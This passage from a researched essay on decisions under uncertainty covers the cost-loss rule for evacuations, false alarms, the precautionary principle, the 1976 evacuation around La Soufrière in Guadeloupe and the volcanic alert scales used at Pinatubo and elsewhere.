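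A rough calculation shows why this changed the answer. If evacuation costs US$50 per person per day and a life is valued at US$1 million, both figures from Gulia and colleagues, evacuation is worthwhile when a resident's daily chance of death is at least 1 in 20,000. An earthquake with a 0.01% chance of happening would have to kill half the people in the weak buildings to justify evacuating them, compared with only about 1% if the chance were 0.45%.

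Gulia and colleagues knew the outcome when they did their calculation, and they caution that the method still needs testing on other sequences, including ones with no large earthquake afterwards. Even if their 0.45% was right, evacuating that day would have been the correct decision, though it would almost certainly have looked like a mistake.

A large relative increase can still leave the danger small, as in the Salton Sea swarm. Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2014), in *Time-varying loss forecast for an earthquake scenario in Basel, Switzerland*, simulated a repeat of the city's 1356 earthquake. One minute after the main shock, a resident's chance of dying within 24 hours was 41,000 times the long-term average, but still only 0.04%. That was enough to justify evacuating some districts, but the analysis did not support evacuating before the main shock. In *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic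 Risk during an Earthquake Sequence* (2016), the same researchers found that a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more would justify evacuating the city centre before the main shock.

Cheaper measures are justified at lower probabilities of danger. After earthquakes in Emilia, northern Italy, in May 2012, restocking emergency supplies would have cost an estimated €1,000 and could have averted a loss of €500,000, so it was worthwhile if the probability of that loss exceeded 0.2%.

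### Objections to the rule

Officials who refuse to evacuate imply a price for a life, even though many people object to setting one. With the Vesuvius figures, refusing at a 5% chance of an eruption makes sense only if a life is worth less than €1.6 million. Waiting until the chance reaches 50% implies a value below €160,000. Stating the value openly at least lets people challenge it. Marzocchi and Woo suggest using the same minimum value for everyone, but lost income still counts as a cost, so a district of high earners would have a higher threshold for evacuation than a poor one.

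Experts often can't agree on a precise probability either, but they may not need to, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and their estimates run from 15% to 40%, every estimate supports acting. When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, officials can average them, weighting each by how much they trust it. But the L'Aquila models differed by a factor of about 50, so the result would have depended almost entirely on how much weight officials gave to an untested method.

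Preparation can reduce this problem. Marzocchi and Woo's *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007) recommends setting the rules while a volcano is quiet, so that others can examine the scientific inputs before a crisis. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* suggests using a library of probabilities from past eruptions as a benchmark. Neither measure would produce a reliable probability for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

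The rule can also give extreme answers when the possible loss is enormous. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people and each life is valued at $1 million, a $1 trillion measure that would prevent it is worth taking once the probability reaches 0.1%. Counting future generations could lower the threshold so far that a stranger's unsupported claim would meet it. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a problem of this kind.

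Part of the reply is that L is only the loss the measure would avert. If the $1 trillion measure has only a 1% chance of working, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%. A drastic measure may also create serious dangers of its own, and C should include them. And if the threshold is below the base rate, the measure is worth taking permanently, so officials have no reason to wait for a warning sign. These corrections help but don't solve the problem, because nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, and with a large enough loss the decision depends on that difference. Any calculation of a threshold for halting AI training, including the one in a later section, has the same difficulty.

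C adds up everyone's costs without regard to who pays them, which also raises a question of fairness. A farmer may lose a herd while the official who ordered the evacuation loses nothing, and the long evacuation in Guadeloupe in 1976 left many people with such costs. *Livelihoods, Wellbeing and the Risk to Life During Volcanic Eruptions* finds that poor conditions in shelters and the need to protect property can draw evacuees back during dangerous periods. People who have been displaced before may also be reluctant to leave again.

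Marzocchi and Woo argue that compensating evacuees with food rations or a living allowance reduces their costs and so lowers the threshold for evacuation. For society as a whole, though, such payments mostly move the cost to taxpayers. They lower society's threshold only if they save more lives, for example by persuading more people to leave and stay away.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

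If most justified warnings are false alarms, people may stop responding to them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The rule can include this as a cost. Let K be the future harm from one false alarm. Acting then costs an extra K whenever the event does not happen, and the threshold becomes:

p ≥ (C + K) / (L + K)

If acting costs €10 million and would avert a loss of €100 million, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. Adding a K of €5 million for the trust lost through a false alarm raises that threshold to about 14%. A miss can also damage trust, and counting that harm would lower the threshold. The size of K has to be estimated from evidence.

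LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect with a game in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a computer. In one condition, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%). People trusted and followed the advice less in the second condition. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the effect was moderate, and telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

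A second experiment suggests why probabilities help. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game based on the cost-loss rule. In each round, students could either pay for protection, at 25 or 75 tokens depending on their group, or risk losing 100. They saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation, both or neither. Students did better with recommendations when the best choice was the one that was usually best, and better with probabilities when they needed to depart from it, as residents must when they leave home. Recommendations to do something unusual suffered more from the cry-wolf effect, which the researchers attribute to the false certainty of recommendations. Students who saw both kinds of information got most of the benefits of each.

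Students playing for tokens may not behave like families facing a tornado, but the cry-wolf effect has also appeared in field data. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, using data from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The study measured casualties, not whether people took shelter, so it supports the cry-wolf explanation only indirectly.

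Other field studies, including Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) on repeated hurricane evacuation orders, have found no clear effect. At the other extreme, a dam-failure siren in the small town of Carnation, Washington, has gone off repeatedly by mistake. The mayor told Nautilus for *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that he drives to the evacuation site each time and nobody joins him. It may matter to residents that the hurricane orders were reasonable responses to real storms, while the siren was faulty.

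The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective over time, and that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. The evidence supports raising the threshold for acting somewhat to account for lost trust, but not waiting until an event is more likely than not. An agency can limit the loss of trust by publishing the probability with the warning. Residents who know officials evacuated on a 10% chance have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

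### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to the cost-loss rule. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is compatible with the cost-loss rule, under which officials should also act well before they are certain. But it gives no threshold, so an official cannot use it to decide whether a 2% chance is enough to justify acting.

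Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a possibly dangerous activity. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and environmental advocates, takes this approach. This spares officials from estimating a probability that nobody knows. Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks too, so a strong principle applied consistently would forbid both acting and not acting. For example, the United States stopped its 1976 swine influenza vaccinations after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

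Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits when the precautionary principle applies. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, would give up little by choosing it, and could not accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. An evacuation of Naples would fail the second condition, because spending months away from home is a heavy loss. AI companies would probably say that a long halt in training fails it too, because they expect large benefits from continuing.

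## Acting while experts disagree: Guadeloupe, 1976

In August 1976, French officials evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Some of their scientific advisers thought a deadly eruption might be close, while the best-known adviser saw no immediate danger. The feared eruption never came, and one of the main pieces of evidence for it turned out to be wrong.

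The first sign was a swarm of 30 small earthquakes in late July 1975 at La Soufrière, which normally had about 15 a month. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) records what followed. Nearly 300 more earthquakes came in November and December. Michel Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, warned the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, that the unrest could lead to an eruption, and the prefect then asked for an emergency plan. There were 607 earthquakes in March 1976, and about 200 people left voluntarily. At the end of April, Feuillard told officials that an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued.

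On 22 May the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, visited Guadeloupe and asked for a zero-risk policy. The only way to achieve zero risk near an active volcano is to move everyone away for good. The policy also meant that when experts disagreed, officials would tend to follow whoever was most worried, because it is hard to call the risk zero when any adviser sees a danger.

La Soufrière exploded on the morning of 8 July. It was a phreatic eruption, in which underground water turns to steam and bursts out, carrying old rock but no new magma. Ash blocked the daylight for 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the account, and about 25,000 people fled without an official order. The prefect evacuated the hospitals and a prison, but on 10 July he asked everyone else to return to normal life.

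### Tazieff's reassurance

Haroun Tazieff, a well-known volcanologist, arrived five days after the explosion. He headed volcanology at the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), which ran the island's observatory. *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976) explained why he thought people could go home. The explosion had lasted 20 minutes at most and had thrown out only old material. The gases had been no hotter than boiling water, and the water from the vents had become much less acidic within days. La Soufrière had no violent eruption in its historical record, and earthquake crises on nearby Montserrat had ended without one.

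Tazieff thought there was almost no chance of an eruption in the next several days. If one did begin, he expected at least two days between the first signs and any violent climax, so people would have time to leave. He therefore thought that each day the volcano remained unchanged, officials could count on about another week of calm.

Tazieff wrote that he had been categorical in public to shorten the voluntary evacuation. He was more cautious in his report, where he acknowledged that the continuing earthquakes were hard to interpret and that a longer or stronger eruption would probably be much harder to judge. Most evacuees had returned by 22 July. Tazieff left for Ecuador soon afterwards, having advised the prefect to consult John Tomblin, head of a seismic research unit in Trinidad, if activity increased again.

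### The evacuation

It did increase, with three more explosions in late July and another on 9 August. The next day, Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was. Assuming that a large eruption needed magma, his overall estimate was:

0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, or 12.5%

On 12 August the volcano gave off more ash, and some scientists reported that 40% of it was fresh volcanic glass, which they took as evidence of new magma. Robert Brousse, head of a government-appointed scientific committee, returned to the island the next day. He agreed with Feuillard and Tomblin that there was magma at depth and that an eruption could be imminent. By then officials had begun evacuating the most exposed communities.

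On 15 August the three scientists told officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave the danger area. The prefect ordered an evacuation covering 73,600 people. About 33,600 had already gone, and the remaining 40,000 left by nine that evening without injuries. Around 2,000 refused to go. Most of those who fled believed the volcano was about to explode, according to de Vanssay (1979), in *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe*.

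The prefect encouraged that belief. On 16 August, the day of the strongest earthquake in the crisis, he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Six days earlier, Tomblin had put the chance of a large eruption at 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7. To move from those odds to 9,999 to 1 in favour, the prefect would have needed evidence about 70,000 times as likely to appear before a large eruption as without one. The glass was much weaker evidence than that. Even if it had proved that magma was present, Tomblin's figures would have implied a 50% chance of a large eruption.

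The prefect may have meant that some kind of eruption was nearly certain, which was a much safer claim after five explosions. But residents had good reason to think he meant a disaster. The local newspaper's front-page headline on the day of the evacuation was "We are heading for catastrophe", according to *L'affaire de la Soufrière*, a critical account by Sabroux, a volcanologist who witnessed the dispute. The newspaper also mentioned an explosion as powerful as several atomic bombs.

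The prefect could have justified the evacuation as a precaution without being nearly certain of a disaster. A 12.5% chance would still have been a reasonable estimate after no disaster occurred, but he predicted one with near certainty and was wrong.

### The "fresh glass"

Magma that cools quickly can form glass. Hot, acidic water inside a volcano gradually turns old glass and rock into clay, so unaltered glass in the ash suggested that magma had arrived recently. If new magma was feeding the explosions, they might lead to a much more violent eruption.

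The Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*, a collection of bulletins mostly written during the crisis, records further reports of glass in the ash on several days in late August. On 25 August the glass fragments seemed to be getting larger and more common. The later reports were weaker confirmation, and weaker evidence of a worsening trend, than they appeared, because if scientists had misjudged the first grains, they could easily misjudge similar grains in the next sample.

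Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States examined ash from the explosion of 30 August and found no fresh glass. About 95% of the ash was altered material such as clay, and the rest was fragments of rock and crystal. Hincks and colleagues list another result for the same explosion, dated 31 August, in which 85% of the ash was glass from magma. Samples from one explosion can differ, but a difference this large is very unlikely.

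By 19 September, Los Alamos had also found no fresh glass in the ash of 8 July. The next day, more than five weeks after the first report, Claude Allègre, the new director of IPGP, told the prefect that there was no fresh glass. The Global Volcanism Program noted that month that scientists now regarded the earlier reports as errors.

Later research traced some of the glass to pumice from La Soufrière's eruption of about 1530, which the 1976 explosions had thrown out again. Some of the supposed glass may have been clay. Studies published after the evacuation put the unaltered glass at no more than 10% of the ash by weight, far below the 40% and 85% that officials heard about in August.

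Hincks and colleagues describe the glass as pivotal because no other evidence clearly showed that magma was rising. Proof of magma would have raised Tomblin's estimate from 12.5% to 50%, which suggests how much the glass mattered. But he made that estimate two days before the first report of glass, and August had 5,989 earthquakes, about 400 times the normal monthly rate. Even without the glass, officials would have had a case for evacuating, though a weaker one.

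### What the scientists disagreed about

Brousse had reasons for alarm besides the glass. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year, which had not happened before the volcano's earlier steam eruptions. He also believed magmatic gases were present. Many of the scientists thought a violent eruption, if it came, would probably come early in the activity, as it had at Mont Pelée on neighbouring Martinique, where about 28,000 people died in 1902. If they were right, waiting for clearer signs could be fatal. Still, Brousse's evidence didn't support calling the process irreversible.

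Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted him. The next day La Soufrière exploded while Tazieff, Allègre and other scientists were at the summit. Flying rocks injured four of them, including Tazieff, but he still advised that people could safely return to work during the day.

Allègre reached the island only after the evacuation, so he was advising on whether to continue it. In mid-September he and a colleague, G. Aubert, reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation and that major events were likely within weeks or months. Five days later Allègre corrected the record on the volcanic glass. The corrected finding removed one of the main reasons for his pessimism.

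In *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, Beauducel and Besson (2008) reduce the dispute between Allègre and Tazieff to whether the eruption was purely steam-driven, with a low immediate risk, or magma had risen and things could get worse. The dispute was also about how much warning people would get before a dangerous eruption, given that a complete evacuation took three days.

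In July, Tazieff had promised at least two days' warning. Even if he was right about the volcano, two days would not have been enough for a three-day evacuation. The last 40,000 people left in about 12 hours on 15 August, but tens of thousands had already gone. Sabroux, who largely takes Tazieff's side, accepts that Tazieff's reassurance should have come with reliable arrangements for raising the alarm. He also doubts that the instruments of 1976 could have given enough notice of a major eruption.

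The volcano's five known steam eruptions between 1690 and 1956 had all ended without new magma reaching the surface, which supported Tazieff. Later eruptions elsewhere supported the other side. Steam explosions came before magma eruptions at Mount St Helens, Pinatubo and Unzen, with gaps of seven weeks to six months. The same sequence began in 1995 at Montserrat, which Tazieff had used as an example of harmless earthquakes. But these later examples include only volcanoes that went on to erupt magma, so they can't show how often steam explosions end without a magma eruption.

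The argument also became a fight over who ran French volcanology. On 6 September, Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish Tazieff's volcanology service, and took temporary charge of the observatories. He gave administrative reasons, including Tazieff's frequent expeditions, and offered to discuss a future role for him. In late October the institute's board removed Tazieff as head of the volcano observatories, and he resigned. Allègre may have had good reasons for reorganising the service, but doing it during the crisis made it harder for officials to know whether other IPGP scientists felt free to disagree with him.

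### Going home

The prefect let people back in stages. From 6 September they could enter most of the evacuated area during the day to work, though they needed individual permits for the places nearest the volcano. In October he allowed people to stay overnight in several towns, and by the end of the month they could visit the town of Basse-Terre by day without a permit. Léon Steinmetz, the seismologist who took over the scientific team in late September, publicly admitted some of the errors, including his own institute's. Sabroux credits him with shortening the evacuation.

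At the prefect's request, the French authorities also sought an outside opinion from a committee of eight scientists, which met in Paris from 15 to 18 November under the American geophysicist Frank Press. The committee endorsed the August evacuation, judged that the danger was now low and recommended that people return. It did not decide whether magma had risen. Most of its members came from outside France, but it was not entirely independent, since one member, Richard Fiske of the United States, had helped set up instruments on the volcano in August.

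The government set 1 December as the date for residents to return. Some were reluctant because ash and gas were still reaching their towns, and the evacuation wound down over the following weeks. The volcano exploded nine more times between January and March 1977, including one of the largest explosions of the crisis, but nobody died. Officials had accepted a risk in December that a zero-risk policy would not have allowed.

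By one estimate, the evacuation cost US$342 million at 1976 exchange rates, or about 60% of Guadeloupe's yearly output, not counting uninsured belongings and lost livestock. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, describe the bitterness that followed. The evacuation reinforced an existing policy of moving the banana port from Basse-Terre to Pointe-à-Pitre, the island's economic centre, and many people still believe that officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

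Sabroux goes further and argues that the main purpose of keeping people away so long was to show Guadeloupeans how helpless they were without France. His evidence for that motive is thin. His complaint that scientists published unchecked results and were slow to withdraw them is stronger. The crisis is still debated, and IPGP's *SOUFRIÈRE_50* (2026) announced a week-long anniversary conference in Guadeloupe with risk and uncertainty among its themes.

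### Reconstructing the probabilities

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out how dangerous the volcano should have looked in 1976. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The diagram connects things nobody can see, such as rising magma, to observations, such as earthquakes or sulphur dioxide. Experts estimate how likely each observation would be with and without rising magma. A computer then works backwards from the actual observations to the probability of an eruption.

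The network also allows for signs that are not independent. Suppose, as a made-up example, that we start with Tomblin's 25% chance of magma, and that magma disturbs the underground water 90% of the time, while the water is disturbed 30% of the time without magma. Earthquakes and stronger steam vents each appear 80% of the time when the water is disturbed, and 10% of the time when it isn't.

| Evidence | Chance that magma is present |
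|---|---|
| Neither sign checked yet | 25% |
| Earthquakes only | 44% |
| Both signs, wrongly treated as independent | 65% |
| Both signs, allowing for their shared cause | 49% |

Once someone has seen the earthquakes, the steam adds little, because both are mainly evidence that the water is disturbed.

The real network had ten kinds of observation and five hidden processes. The probabilities came from seven volcanologists, some of whom also wrote the study, who met for two days in November 2007. They discussed the evidence, then each gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for every quantity. The true value was meant to have only a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The researchers weighted all seven experts equally and ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from the combined ranges, so that the result reflected the experts' uncertainty.

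For the three months after 31 August 1976, the average result was about a 50% chance of no eruption and a 40% chance of a magma eruption, possibly with a sideways blast, leaving about 10% for a steam eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not clearly favour either side, that the very confident claims of 1976 were hard to justify, and that the decision to evacuate was defensible.

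The network had given only about a 10% chance to what actually happened, which was nine more steam explosions by 10 November. The researchers explain that it took no account of the explosions that had already occurred. There had been eight, which made more of them likely. This failure doesn't show that the 40% estimate for magma was wrong, but it is a reason not to treat that number as precise.

The 40% also includes the mistaken glass. The researchers entered it as a genuine observation because they wanted to reconstruct what people believed at the time. That is a fair way to judge the officials, who had no better information, but it doesn't give the best estimate of the real danger. The network had already put the chance of a magma eruption at about 30% in early July, before anyone reported glass, so the error was not the only reason for concern. (The 30% is a median and the 40% a mean,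 so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the glass mattered.)

### Can a decision be right if the event never comes?

As at Vesuvius, an evacuation around La Soufrière could be justified and still prove unnecessary. Tomblin's 12.5% was above the 10% threshold for Vesuvius. That threshold was for a different place and a three-month evacuation, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that leaving in August was reasonable.

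The length of the evacuation is harder to defend than the August decision to order it. By late September the glass had been discredited, and the number of earthquakes had dropped from 5,989 in August to 1,716. A report from France's atomic energy commission had found no new magmatic gas. The prefect started reopening the area, but the full return was still more than two months away.

Tazieff may have been wrong about the volcano even though it didn't erupt. According to Hincks and colleagues, the more widely accepted explanation is that magma rose in 1976 but stopped before reaching the surface. The main alternative is that minerals or shifting rock sealed in the underground water until the pressure broke through. If magma did rise, Brousse was right about it, although the glass was bad evidence, and Tazieff was right that people could safely have stayed.

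People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* gives the example of Montserrat, which had three periods of unrest between the 1890s and the 1960s but no eruption. If each had a one-in-five chance of causing one, the chance of at least one eruption was 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the quiet century that Tazieff found reassuring may have been luck.

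Hindsight can also distort a reanalysis. The seven experts knew that La Soufrière did not erupt magma in 1976, which may have made them underestimate the danger. But they also knew about Mount St Helens and the later eruption on Montserrat, which could have raised their estimates. Hincks and colleagues admit that the experts could not return to the thinking of 1976. They add that a later study of how the earthquakes had moved may have influenced the experts' answers, and that some of the group's probabilities may be too high.

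One of the authors, Willy Aspinall, had helped monitor the volcano during the crisis, and another, Jean-Christophe Komorowski, later ran the Guadeloupe observatory. Their knowledge was valuable, but neither was a neutral judge. A better test would give experts the records of many past crises without naming the volcanoes, then check whether eruptions followed in about 40% of the cases where they put the chance of an eruption at 40%.

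### Procedures that would have helped

Structured expert elicitation is a formal way of collecting experts' judgements. It starts with a precise question, such as how likely a magma eruption is within three months. The experts review the evidence together, then answer privately so nobody has to contradict a superior in front of the group. Organisers can ask test questions with known answers and give more weight to experts who do well on them. The 2007 group did not use such weights because it was small and its members had different specialities.

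Asking the experts a precise question would have cleared up part of the dispute in 1976. Tazieff's July forecast covered the next several days, while Allègre's September report covered the coming weeks and months, so both could have been right. Collecting experts' judgements is also fast enough for an emergency. On Montserrat in 1995 and 1996, scientists repeatedly collected them in about an hour and processed them in another.

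But a combined estimate can hide the disagreement that officials most need to know about. If half the experts say 5% and half say 95%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. The organisers should show the individual answers and ask what evidence would bring the two groups closer. In Guadeloupe, the obvious way to get such evidence was to re-examine the ash.

An independent laboratory could have examined part of the same sample without knowing the first result, and compared it with pumice from the volcano's older eruptions. Consulting more experts won't expose a faulty sample if they all rely on it. Until the second result arrived, scientists could have allowed for the chance of an error. Suppose they would report fresh glass 60% of the time if magma were present and 20% of the time if it were not, since old pumice can look new. The report would then raise Tomblin's 25% chance of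 magma to 50%, and the chance of a large eruption from 12.5% to 25%. Treating the glass as proof of magma would raise the chance of a large eruption to 50%.

Officials could have evacuated people on 15 August without waiting for the laboratory, and set a date to reconsider once the result came back. Slow analysis is still a problem, however. At Merapi in Indonesia in 2010, ash from three days before scientists first saw a new lava dome contained bubbly material that might have been a useful warning, but nobody analysed it until months later.

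Officials could also have published the range of estimates and the reasons for it. Hincks and colleagues cite experiments on intelligence forecasts in which decision-makers found forecasters who gave a range more credible than those who gave a single number, and blamed them less in hindsight. Residents who lost months of income might be less forgiving. But telling them in August that the experts disagreed, and that the chance of a disaster might be about one in eight, would have given them an honest reason to leave and a better basis for deciding when to go back.

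## Matching the response to the level of alert

In July 1976 the prefect of Guadeloupe asked people to return to normal life, and five weeks later he ordered the evacuation of 73,600 people. A staged response might have given him more options between those two. At volcanoes, an alert level usually sums up the evidence for each stage, but formal alert scales became common only after the 1980s.

### How an alert scale is built

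Winson and colleagues found five components in the volcanic alert scales of 11 countries, though not every scale has all five. A scale may list the signs that define each level, such as small earthquakes or changes in gas. It may also describe the volcano's state in a phrase such as "minor eruption in progress", and give a time frame for a possible eruption. Some scales recommend an action, such as closing the area around the crater. Each level also has a number or a colour. On most numbered scales a higher number is more serious, but in a few countries level 1 is the most serious, which could badly mislead a visitor.

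More levels allow finer distinctions but make a scale harder to use. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt, in Alaska, and fell 4 kilometres before they restarted. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) describes how the head of the local observatory proposed a four-colour code for airlines. At a staff meeting, the specialists expanded it into a six-by-six grid that satisfied everyone, but afterwards they went back to four colours. The code later became the international standard for aviation.

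Emergency managers may need more detail than residents do. The alert system for Popocatépetl, a volcano in Mexico, has seven levels for the authorities and three colours for the public. Epidemic alerts have fewer steps, and the World Health Organization had only one level of international emergency until it gained a second in 2025.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions opened new vents on 2 April 1991. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) had no instruments there, so it set up a seismograph. It recorded about 500 small earthquakes and advised everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit to leave. About 5,000 people went to evacuation camps, most of them Aeta, the indigenous people of the mountain.

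A USGS team joined PHIVOLCS in late April. Nobody knew what signs had come before Pinatubo's earlier eruptions, so the scientists decided they could not promise a prediction. On 13 May they introduced a five-level alert scale instead. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes the scale and its later changes.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning | In force from | Evacuation radius |
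|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used in 1991 | None |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May | 10 km |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within two weeks | 5 June | 10 km |
| 4 | Intense unrest | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | 20 km |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June | 20 km, then 30 km (14 June) and 40 km (15 June) |

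The sources differ slightly on the date of the 20-kilometre evacuation zone. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, dates it to 7 June. According to Punongbayan and colleagues, only the province on the western side ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave that day, and PHIVOLCS recommended a 20-kilometre evacuation on all sides two days later.

The evacuation radius did not increase with every alert level. Level 3 brought no wider evacuation than Level 2, though it did lead officials to speed up their planning. Level 5 covered three different radii. The scientists had reached the top of the scale six days before the main eruption, so after that they could signal growing danger only by widening the radius.

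They also had a hazard map showing the most exposed areas. But a regional civil defence director told them that a circle, drawn with a pencil on a string, would be the easiest zone to understand and enforce. A circle was also easy to enlarge. The drawback was that some people fled who would have done better to stay and clear ash from their roofs, while people in greater danger could not find transport.

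PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 3 partly because of a false report of new lava. It went to Level 5 after observers mistook a different kind of ash current for a pyroclastic flow. Newhall's *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021) reports that some of the team thought Level 5 was premature. Newhall thinks that Raymundo Punongbayan, the director of PHIVOLCS, could have lost his job if the volcano had not erupted. The higher level persuaded more people to leave before the large explosions began on 12 June. The error was much like the report of fresh glass in Guadeloupe, but few people had reason to complain because the volcano erupted.

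PHIVOLCS could only recommend an evacuation. Local officials and disaster councils gave the orders, and American commanders decided for themselves to move 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base on 10 June. Most of these decision-makers had begun contingency plans loosely tied to the alert levels. In a survey of 234 residents, Tayag and colleagues found that 58% had left when and as advised, while 23% had delayed. Of those who received an evacuation order, 30% received it at least two days late, a serious delay when the alert rose from Level 3 to Level 5 in four days.

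The eruption of 15 June was one of the largest of the twentieth century. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 of the people who fled would otherwise have died. They put the death toll at 200 to 300, while Newhall later put it at about 400. Most victims died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon. The scientists had treated falling ash as more of a nuisance than a deadly hazard.

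The wording of the scale also caused trouble. The scientists used "eruption possible within 2 weeks" to mean that they could no longer rule one out for that period, but journalists and residents took it as a prediction. When Level 4 had lasted 24 hours without an explosion, critics complained that the scientists were wrong. One military commander thought Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate his base.

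Level 5 became a problem in July 1992, when lava began to build a dome in the crater lake. This was technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS raised the alert straight from Level 3 to Level 5 and kept it there for months, although residents could see nothing happening. PHIVOLCS kept the danger zone at 10 kilometres, but one town council assumed that Level 5 meant a repeat of June 1991 and ordered people out of villages beyond the zone. That December, PHIVOLCS reserved Level 5 for large explosive eruptions and changed "24 hours" to "hours to days".

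Pinatubo was also a fairly easy case for an alert scale, because its unrest escalated quickly, without long pauses. A scale designed for a steady build-up is much harder to apply to a volcano that stays restless for years.

### Should a level trigger action?

The designers of an alert scale must decide whether each level triggers specific measures or only informs the people who choose them. On Montserrat, the alert level for each zone determines who may enter it. Japan's volcano alert levels specify measures, while those in the United States do not. The levels used in the Philippines in 1991 were somewhere between the two.

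Tying responses automatically to alert levels saves time and lets people argue about the measures while the volcano is quiet. But it also means that a level set too high by mistake causes an unnecessary evacuation, and it makes no allowance for unforeseen circumstances, such as a typhoon during an eruption.

Papale (2017), in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, argues that scientists should not set alert levels where a city is at risk. A volcano changes continuously, so he sees no scientific reason to divide its condition into levels. The levels matter only because people act on them, so a scientist who raises the level is making a decision for society, even if the scale mentions no measures. In most countries, scientists have no mandate to do that. Vague definitions make this worse, because the scientist has to judge when a "slight" change has become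 a "moderate" one.

Papale wants scientists to publish the probability of an eruption and its uncertainty. Officials, advised by other experts, would then decide what probability justifies each measure, and would be responsible for any alert levels. This division of labour fits the cost-loss rule. Scientists tried their part of it in a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, where another group simulated the volcano's signals and the scientists calculated each day the probability of an eruption within a week.

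He accepts simple alert levels where responding causes little disruption. Losing an aircraft is so much worse than diverting it that even a small chance of ash justifies a diversion. A small chance of an eruption likewise justifies evacuating a few people from a remote volcano.

Formally separating roles may not remove the pressure on scientists. In Italy the national Department of Civil Protection sets the alert levels, but usually on the advice of a commission of scientists. Papale thinks the commission's members probably end up weighing social and political consequences too.

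Fearnley found such pressures when she studied how scientists and officials used alert levels at the five US volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. Scientists considered social and political factors when they chose a level, although USGS policy was to rely on science alone. Indonesia's volcano agency similarly kept the level down at Sinabung in 2013 during ash eruptions that threatened few people. Papale concludes that scientists should stop making this choice, while Fearnley wants scientists and officials to make it together, in the open.

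In their reply to Papale, Fearnley and Beaven argue that scientists cannot confine themselves to science when they explain a danger to people who have to act on it. Officials need credible information that is relevant to their decision, and they need to trust the process that produced it, so scientists have to talk with them. When a US observatory changes an alert level, its staff first phone the main agencies, which can then ask what the data mean. A level that contains little information can therefore still be useful, because changing it prompts these calls. Fearnley and Beaven also point out that Papale works at an institute devoted mainly to research, while the USGS has a duty to serve the public. Their evidence comes only from USGS scientists and users of their alerts, so it may not apply everywhere.

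Pinatubo offers some support for their view. On 17 May 1991 the scientists showed civil defence officials and American commanders a diagram of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The officials seemed to understand it, but the scientists never learned whether anyone used it. Most people they dealt with wanted a single best guess. The alert levels, by contrast, directly shaped the evacuations.

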